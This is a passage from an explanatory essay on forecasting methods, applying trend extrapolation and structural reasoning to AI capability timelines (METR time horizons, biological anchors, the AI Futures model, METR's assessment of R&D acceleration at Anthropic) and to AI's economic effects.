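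Finally, the relations in a model can change when people's expectations change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists now call it the **Lucas critique**. Suppose a shop's sales rise by 50% whenever it holds a surprise one-week sale with 20% off. Its model predicts that a permanent 20% cut will also raise sales by 50%. But many customers were stocking up because they expected the price to go back up. Once the cut is permanent, they have no reason to stock up, so sales rise much less than the 50% the shop correctly measured for temporary cuts.

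The Lucas critique also applies to trends, since a past trend reflects how people behaved under past prices and rules. Economists' usual remedy is to model what people want and expect instead of what they did. This is sensible, but wants and expectations are harder to measure, so estimation error becomes a problem again. Meese and Rogoff considered whether shifting relations explained their result, and noted that the usual equation linking money demand to income and interest rates had broken down in the 1970s. They doubted that instability alone explained why the "no change" forecast did best.

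### Detailed stories

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its author adds. If it requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, the probability is about 11%. A reader who finds each step likely can easily conclude, mistakenly, that the whole scenario is likely too.

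Details can even make a story seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the year ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times higher, although its scenario can't happen without the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

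Multiplying the steps can also give too low a probability. Each 80% must assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people often forget. If unions have already won a four-day week in factories, for example, a four-day week in offices becomes more likely. The outcome may also come about in some other way. If the five-step story has a 33% chance, and there is a 20% chance of reaching the same outcome when the story fails, the forecast should give the outcome a probability of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20 = 46%.

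### When to trust the trend and when to trust structure

A trend is easier to trust when its series is long and consistently measured, because the estimate of its growth rate is then more accurate. For the same reason, the forecast should extend no further into the future than the data extend into the past. It also helps if many independent people or firms contribute to the trend, so that no single decision can stop it. The inputs that drive the trend must be able to keep growing, and people should have little reason to change their behaviour because of the trend.

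Structural reasoning is more useful when there is a known limit, or when people are likely to respond strongly to a price or policy. It also helps when an accounting identity links the outcome to its parts. For instance, the number of bank tellers equals the number of branches multiplied by the tellers per branch, so a forecaster can ask which part is about to change. Structural reasoning is also useful when the outcome has no past data, because there is no trend to extend.

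The table applies these conditions to the five cases.

| Condition | Solar module prices, from 2013 | Processor clock speed, from about 2000 | Weekly working hours, from 1929 | Bank tellers, from 2010 | US electricity use, from the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the trend** | | | | | |
| Long, consistent series | Yes | Yes | Yes, but most of the fall was recent | Yes | Yes |
| Many independent contributors | Yes | No, all needed lower voltages | Partly, since one campaign cut hours in many places | Partly, since all customers got phones | Partly, since all users faced higher prices |
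| Inputs can keep growing | Yes | No, voltage was near its floor | Yes | Only if banks kept opening branches | Not for long at 7% a year |
| Horizon no longer than the data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Little reason to react | No, but buyers' reaction helped the trend | Yes | No, but the record included the reaction | No | No |
| **For structure** | | | | | |
| Known limit | No | Yes, heat | No | No | Yes, but distant |
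| Strong price or policy response | Yes | No | Yes, to laws | No, customers responded to a new product | Yes |
| Accounting identity | No | No, but a physical formula for power | No | Yes | Yes, equipment × energy each piece uses |
| No past series | No | No | No | No | No |
| **What worked better** | Trend | Checking the limit | Trend, or a structural forecast with a weak response | Asking what customers still needed | Structure, if it allowed for a slow response to prices |

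The best guide to whether extrapolation would work was whether the inputs could keep growing. They could for solar prices and working hours, where it succeeded, and they couldn't, or not for long, in the three cases where it failed. A long record didn't separate the successes from the failures, because all five cases had one. The horizon didn't either, since it was short enough for extrapolation in all three failures and too long for working hours, where the trend still beat "no change".

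People's reactions broke trends when those reactions were new, as with the response to a sudden jump in energy prices. Solar buyers' reaction to falling prices probably helped prices fall further, and workers' reaction to higher productivity was already reflected in the historical data. A forecaster should therefore ask whether people have a reason to do something they weren't doing while the trend was forming.

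None of the five cases tests the last condition, because each had a past data series. The table is also easier to fill in with hindsight. In 2010, for example, few people would have written "only if banks kept opening branches" next to thirty years of stable teller numbers.

### Start from the trend

These results support starting from the trend and departing from it only for a stated reason. The forecaster should give the cause, date, direction and size of any departure. "Growth will probably slow at some point" gives only a direction, so nobody can test it or use it to plan.

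Suppose electricity use in a region stands at 100 and has long grown by 7% a year. If the trend continues, use will reach 197 after ten years. The forecaster thinks the government will introduce strict efficiency standards (the cause) after three years (the date), and that they will cut growth (the direction) to 5% a year (the size). If that happens, use will reach 172. If the forecaster gives the standards a 70% chance, the average forecast is 0.7 × 172 + 0.3 × 197, or about 180. The forecast is more useful if it also gives the two outcomes and their probabilities, because a planner may need to prepare for both.

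Trends also break for reasons nobody has thought of. The forecaster can't name a cause or date for such a break, but can estimate how often breaks happen. If 20 comparable ten-year series contain ten breaks in total, the rate is 10 ÷ 200 = 5% a year. Without comparable series, a rough rule is that a trend that has lasted *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of breaking in the next year. After 18 years, that chance is also 5%.

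The chance of no break falls as the horizon grows:

| Years ahead | Break risk of 2% a year | Break risk of 5% a year | Break risk of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 4% |

If the chance of a break is 5% a year, the trend has a 0.95¹⁰ = 60% chance of lasting ten years. So if the forecaster in the example knows of no planned standards, the most likely outcome is still 197, but the range below it should be wide. If a break would cut growth from 7% to 3%, there is about a one in ten chance that it comes in the first two years, which would leave use at 140 or less in year ten. For forecasts longer than about fourteen years, a break is more likely than not, and the trend is no longer a good central forecast.

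In this method, a specific, well-supported reason to doubt the trend moves the central forecast, while a general suspicion that trends don't last widens the range. Forecasters often let the general suspicion move the central forecast instead. The modellers who guessed at a minimum price for solar did this, and their forecasts were much less accurate than simply extending the trend.

### Averaging several forecasts

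Sometimes a trend and a good structural model give different forecasts, with no clear reason to prefer either. Averaging them usually helps, because their errors partly cancel. If both typically miss by 20% and their errors are unrelated, the average typically misses by 20 ÷ √2 = 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average typically misses by 17%, and if the errors are always identical, averaging doesn't help.

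Armstrong recommends averaging three or four simple methods that are as different as possible, with equal weights. More elaborate weights can make forecasts less accurate. Meese and Rogoff estimated the best weights for combining their exchange rate forecasts, but a mixture of all seven never beat a forecast of no change. Some pairs did, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate.

A forecaster should drop any method with a known fault before averaging. For the American working week in 2056, the outcome extrapolation gives 32.4 hours and the structural forecast gives 30.7, for an average of 31.5. Including the driver extrapolation of 21.4 would lower the average to 28.2, but that method assumes people will want no more goods than they do now, which has been wrong for a century.

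### How far to rely on the record

Five cases can't establish rules with nine conditions, and they aren't a random sample. People still discuss Keynes's fifteen-hour week because it was so wrong, and Moore's law because it lasted so long. Few people write histories of trends that continued for fifteen years and then faded. The cases also overlap, since the price shocks of the 1970s affected energy use, jobs and exchange rates at once.

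Open Philanthropy found that the old forecasts in larger collections were often too vague to check, and that most gave no probabilities and had no simple benchmark for comparison. A 1964 forecast, for example, expected a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. Many forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check their work. Tetlock's project is an exception. Some of its questions looked 25 years ahead, and the last of them come due in 2026.

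Choosing which years of data to use is probably the easiest way to make a method look good in hindsight. Depending on the years chosen, the record of British working hours gave forecasts for 2030 of anything from 16 to 45 hours a week. A forecaster can guard against this by using the whole consistent record by default and also publishing the forecast from its most recent half. When the two forecasts are far apart, the published range should include both.

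## Forecasting when AI will reach a capability

AI forecasters often have to predict an outcome that has no past data series, the one condition that none of the five cases tested. For example, nobody can plot how close AI has come to replacing a scientist in each year since 1990. Until recently, forecasters had to rely on something else they could measure, usually computing power.

### Biological anchors

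In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used analogies with biology to estimate how much computation the training would take, a method known as **biological anchors**. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She spread her probability over these two and several anchors in between.

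Three trends then set the date, and they multiply:

effective computing power = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

This is a driver extrapolation in the first section's terms, and it uses biology to link the driver to the outcome. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The formula has held up better than the numbers she put into it. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, but the rate of 49% a year in the section on computing means a halving every 1.7 years. Her assumption about algorithms was further off. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that in language models it had halved about every eight months. Over a decade, halving every eight months cuts the computing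 needed about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years.

It is too early to judge the accuracy of the predicted date, but a forecaster who tracked only chips and budgets would have missed the fastest of the three trends.

### Forecasting benchmark scores in 2021

Forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, could be checked within a year. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects.

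| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.61 |

The forecasters expected fast progress, but actual progress was much faster. On a third test, which measured how well image recognition resists deliberate tampering, they were slightly too optimistic, so they weren't simply too cautious. The MATH result came mostly from one Google model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which forecasters could hardly have predicted from a single year of earlier scores.

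Benchmark scores are also poorly suited to trend extrapolation. They stop at 100%, and a rise from 40% to 50% on one test isn't obviously comparable to the same rise on another.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a measure without that ceiling, the time a task takes a human expert. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this time strongly predicts whether a model can do the task. Models seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

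METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

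chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and an *s* of 0.8 would succeed on 84% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 21 minutes.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, as with solar prices. The slope of the line gives the **doubling time**.

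A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, not the rate on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, and METR thinks a professional who knows the code would need less.

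### From seven months to about four

METR's first estimate was a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR (2026) revised it in January after increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, 31 of which take people at least eight hours.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
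| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The table's columns show that the pace has picked up in recent years. The same period also looks faster as you read across a row, but only because METR changed the tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better and that they measure a slightly different thing.

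The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

The tasks then became too easy. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind the original estimate had taken people eight hours or less. METR acknowledged in January that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker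 at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

### Working out a date

Extending the trend to a chosen task length takes one line:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In this example, the target is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The target is 167 ÷ 12 = 13.9 times longer, or 3.8 doublings.

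- **Doubling every seven months:** 26.6 months, so April 2028.
- **Doubling every 131 days (4.3 months):** 16.3 months, so June 2027.

The choice of doubling time moves the date by ten months, but uncertainty about the starting point moves it by fifteen. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the faster doubling time, starting from 5.3 hours gives November 2027, and starting from 66 hours gives August 2026, which has already passed.

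### A jump that did not come

Two recent forecasts show how extrapolating a trend compares with arguing from a mechanism. In 2025 companies were greatly expanding **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments that this would lead to very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August.

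GPT-5 came out that month and had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025.

| Forecast for August 2025 | Horizon | Log error | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 56 minutes | −0.90 | 0 |
| Doubling every seven months | 96 minutes | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| Jump to eight hours | 480 minutes | +1.25 | −0.38 |

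Greenblatt treated the jump as plausible but never called it his central forecast, so the last row scores his argument, not his record as a forecaster. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress did speed up by about half. His argument was right about the cause and direction of the change but greatly overstated its size, much like Kurzweil's claim that growth in computing would itself accelerate.

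### A trend forecast that fell behind

Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite error in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the historical pace implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Her median was higher than the trend because recent progress might be faster than the historical pace.

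Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours within weeks. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 had solved, in at least some attempts, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for December was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

METR's old tasks can't show where the year ended, because they don't work for horizons above 16 hours. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows an indirect estimate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used it to estimate that the leading model's *80%* horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September. A model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon, usually several times longer. So if this estimate is about right, progress had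 passed Cotra's median by September, and probably the top of her range.

The next table extends the five-hour horizon of late November 2025 to the end of 2026. Its last column assumes the true figure will be 100 hours.

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Skill if the true figure is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours | 0 |
| Doubling every seven months | 19 hours | 0.44 |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours | 0.52 |
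| Doubling every 131 days | 42 hours | 0.71 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 114 hours | 0.96 |

A trend would have done very well if the forecaster had picked the one based on the fewest models, but few people could have justified that choice in January 2026. Following the earlier advice to publish a forecast from the recent half of the data alongside one from the whole record would have helped, because it would have given a range of 19 hours to 42 or more and shown that the forecast depended on the years chosen.

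### Why the trend might bend upward

The main structural argument about AI timelines is that AI speeds up AI research. Better models write code and run experiments, which produces better models sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026, the first doubling takes 4.3 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

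| Target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | January 2028 |

The bend changes the forecast for the nearer target by only two months. That is much less than the uncertainty in where the curve starts, so a forecaster can't confirm or reject the bend from horizons alone. Taken literally, the accelerating version also reaches an infinite horizon after 43 months, which shows only that a constant 10% can't describe the whole path. When METR compared curves on data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

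### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, explicitly models the feedback loop. Its AI Futures Model combines programming labour, computing power for experiments, and **research taste**, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. As AI takes over more of the programming and then more of the choice of experiments, simulated progress speeds up.

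The model therefore relies on METR's trend for its early years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why their forecasts had moved earlier. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. That change removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

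So a structural model of this kind is partly an extrapolation, and its forecast changes whenever the trend does. It adds judgments about how long a task AI must be able to complete to have the capability, and how strongly automation feeds back into AI progress.

### How AI 2027 has done

The same group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later reviewed its scenario and found that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, AI would reach that level after 35 months, in early 2028.

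By November 2026 the scenario's writers had found one quantity, the amount by which AI speeds up progress, running five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the 65% figure, which averages many different events of 2025, because the five-month lead is for a single quantity in late 2026. But both verdicts come from the scenario's own writers, and the 2026 verdict depends almost entirely on an outside assessment of one company.

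### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

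METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than the headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

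The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

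Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as one unusual jump followed by ordinary progress, but that Anthropic's internal models rule out this reading. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Forecasters outside the company are therefore extrapolating without the most recent data.

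METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up AI had caused. It guessed perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the question either.

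In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. The public statement was accurate but conveyed much less than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

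The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, whose forecast for 2025 had been too fast, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. He was wrong in opposite directions in consecutive years, which suggests how hard this quantity is to forecast.

### Simple extrapolations against the model

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's numbers to revise the AI Futures forecasts. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74.)

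That is more than it may sound, because research needs computing power as well as people. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than 1.7 times. If labour and computing counted equally and computing stayed fixed, labour would have to become 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast when a **superhuman AI researcher** would arrive, meaning when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They compared several quick methods with their full model.

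| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extension of employees' reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
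| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets further automation raise the pace, and because the runs that pass the filter usually start with a better AI researcher. The date moves later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

The quick methods agree fairly well, but they draw on overlapping data, much of it from one company, so they count as fewer than five independent forecasts. The productivity figures are also self-reported by employees, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they may be too high.

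The February 2027 forecast has a bigger weakness. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the probability of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at under 4%. Filtering keeps only the rare runs that reached that speed-up, which is the right procedure if the model is sound. But a result that was so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model beforehand, and a different account of AI research would have given the result a 40% chance. Afterwards the forecaster should be only (0.9 × 0.04) ÷ (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 47% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

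Their overall forecast is later than the filtered model's. All of them now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that the researcher would arrive before 2029.

### How strong the loop is

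Faster progress today doesn't prove that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an "intelligence explosion" afterwards. He divides the loop into three links and asks what each has shown:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability scores brought a large rise in useful labour.
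- **More labour produces more research.** Experiments need computing power, and extra labour can't run them without it. A speed-up of about two times from labour rules out the strictest version of this objection, which some economists hold, but computing could still become the bottleneck a little later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only in larger training runs.
- **More research produces better models.** He thinks this link is slightly stronger than he had believed, since some recent gains came because progress had become easier, as with reinforcement learning.

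The second link is between computing and algorithms. Cotra's formula multiplies them, so faster algorithmic progress can make up for slower growth in computing. But if algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need computing, a shortage of computing slows both. As the section on computing found, the trend in chip spending can't continue for many more years. A forecast that the loop will accelerate therefore assumes that it does so before that growth ends or that it can work without it.

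Reinforcement learning could run into the same limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of a company's training computing and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 31% after three years. It can then grow only a little faster than the total. This prediction meets the last section's standard for departing from a trend, because it gives a cause, a date and a direction.

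### Whether the ruler is sound

The discussion so far assumes that time horizons measure what they appear to measure. Some objections to this assumption are statistical. METR treats each task's human completion time as known exactly, although that time is often based on a few attempts. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis with this uncertainty included.

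The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed a lot. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The two results are consistent, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. It does shift the date of a milestone by log₂(2.3) = 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's strongest testers attempted the hardest tasks, the error would grow with task length and change the slope too.

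Time horizons are also harder to interpret for long tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. Cotra suspects that most projects taking months are bundles of shorter jobs like this. If so, an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself, and a "six-month" horizon would be meaningless. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

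*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas one extra degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat. Whether progress is exponential therefore depends partly on the scale. This criticism applies more strongly to METR's finding about Anthropic than to time horizons. A horizon of ten hours at least describes something, but "1.9 times as fast" compares points gained on an index in two periods, and that ratio measures relative speed only if a point represents the same amount of progress in both.

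### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam bases his objection on data OpenAI and Google have published about the length of real tasks their models can do for employees. He compared these task lengths with the horizons implied by the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long. The companies' figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, compared with the 26.7 hours reconstructed for the leading model in September.

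Nobody in this dispute claims that benchmark tasks resemble ordinary work. METR has said repeatedly that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and on tasks scored by overall quality instead of an automatic check. In the November update, METR researchers judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on such design tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

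For a forecast, the important disagreement is about how fast horizons grow. If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter than clean-task horizons but double just as quickly, they lag by log₂(33) ≈ 5 doublings, which is under two years at 4.3 months each. If they also grow more slowly, the lag widens every month. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. But four months of data from one company is thin evidence for a growth rate, compared with seven years of data on the clean tasks.

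Naam lists three criticisms he has received: the ECI might not be the right measure to convert from; Anthropic, which has published less, might be far ahead of the two companies he studied; and some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Impossible tasks would lower a model's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. If 15% of assigned tasks at every length were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to about four minutes, but its 50% horizon would fall only to 77 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

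So impossible tasks could account for a factor of five or six at 80% success, which is about half of a 33-fold gap when counted in doublings. A comparison at 50% success would be fairer. The companies could also have people attempt a sample of the same tasks to see how many can be done at all.

### Which conditions hold

The table shows how the conditions from the last section apply to two questions: what length of software task AI will be able to do a year or two from now, and when AI will replace the best AI researchers.

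| Condition | Length of software tasks | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Long, consistent series | Partly, since METR has changed the tasks and the fast pace is recent | No |
| Many independent contributors | Partly, since several companies compete but use similar methods and chips | Partly, for the same reason |
| Inputs can keep growing | For a few years at most | For a few years at most |
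| Horizon no longer than the data | Yes | No data |
| Little reason to react | No, since AI now speeds up AI research | No |
| Known limit | None for the models, but the tests run out | None |
| Accounting identity | Yes, spending × computing per dollar × algorithms | Only with a guess at what is enough |
| No past series | No | Yes |

For software tasks, the trend is the better starting point, and the fast and slow doubling times give the range of the forecast. In 2025, the trend predicted progress better than the argument for a jump did. In 2026, progress was faster than the long-run trend and closer to the recent trend.

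No trend directly tracks progress toward a superhuman researcher, so every method in the November comparison has to assume a link to that capability from research taste, ECI points or employees' reports. A structural forecast is useful here because it includes the causes that would change the date. The main one, automation, is already having an effect, which is a specific reason to set the central forecast earlier than a plain trend would. The estimated size of that effect depends on one company's mostly redacted data, which is a reason for a wide range.

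Some tests of these forecasts will come soon. The filtered model gives about even odds that AI will reach the capability by February 2027, so if it hasn't by then, that would be only slight evidence against the model. If it still hasn't by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the whole group of forecasts. A deliberate slowdown would prevent the test, because the forecasts apply only if there isn't one.

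## Forecasting AI's effects on work and growth

Knowing exactly when AI will be able to do an accountant's job isn't enough to forecast how many accountants will have work five years later. That also depends on how many firms use the AI, what they do with the savings and where the accountants go next. But growth and employment, unlike superhuman researchers, have long historical records, so all three kinds of forecast are possible.

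### Three forecasts of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Income per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Total output rose by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, as war orders put idle workers and factories back to work.

Computers made much less difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by about 0.6 percentage points. The decade ending in 2001 was the last in which the whole economy grew by more than 3.5% a year.

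An outcome extrapolation assumes that growth will continue at 2%. This forecast still allows for AI to have an effect, because earlier inventions produced the 2% growth and AI may sustain that rate as their effects fade.

A driver extrapolation assumes that once AI can do most tasks, it will soon do them. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects forecasts from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of 30% or more. Some of these forecasts also rest on a structural argument about AI that does research. But Moll and Imas suspect that many insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

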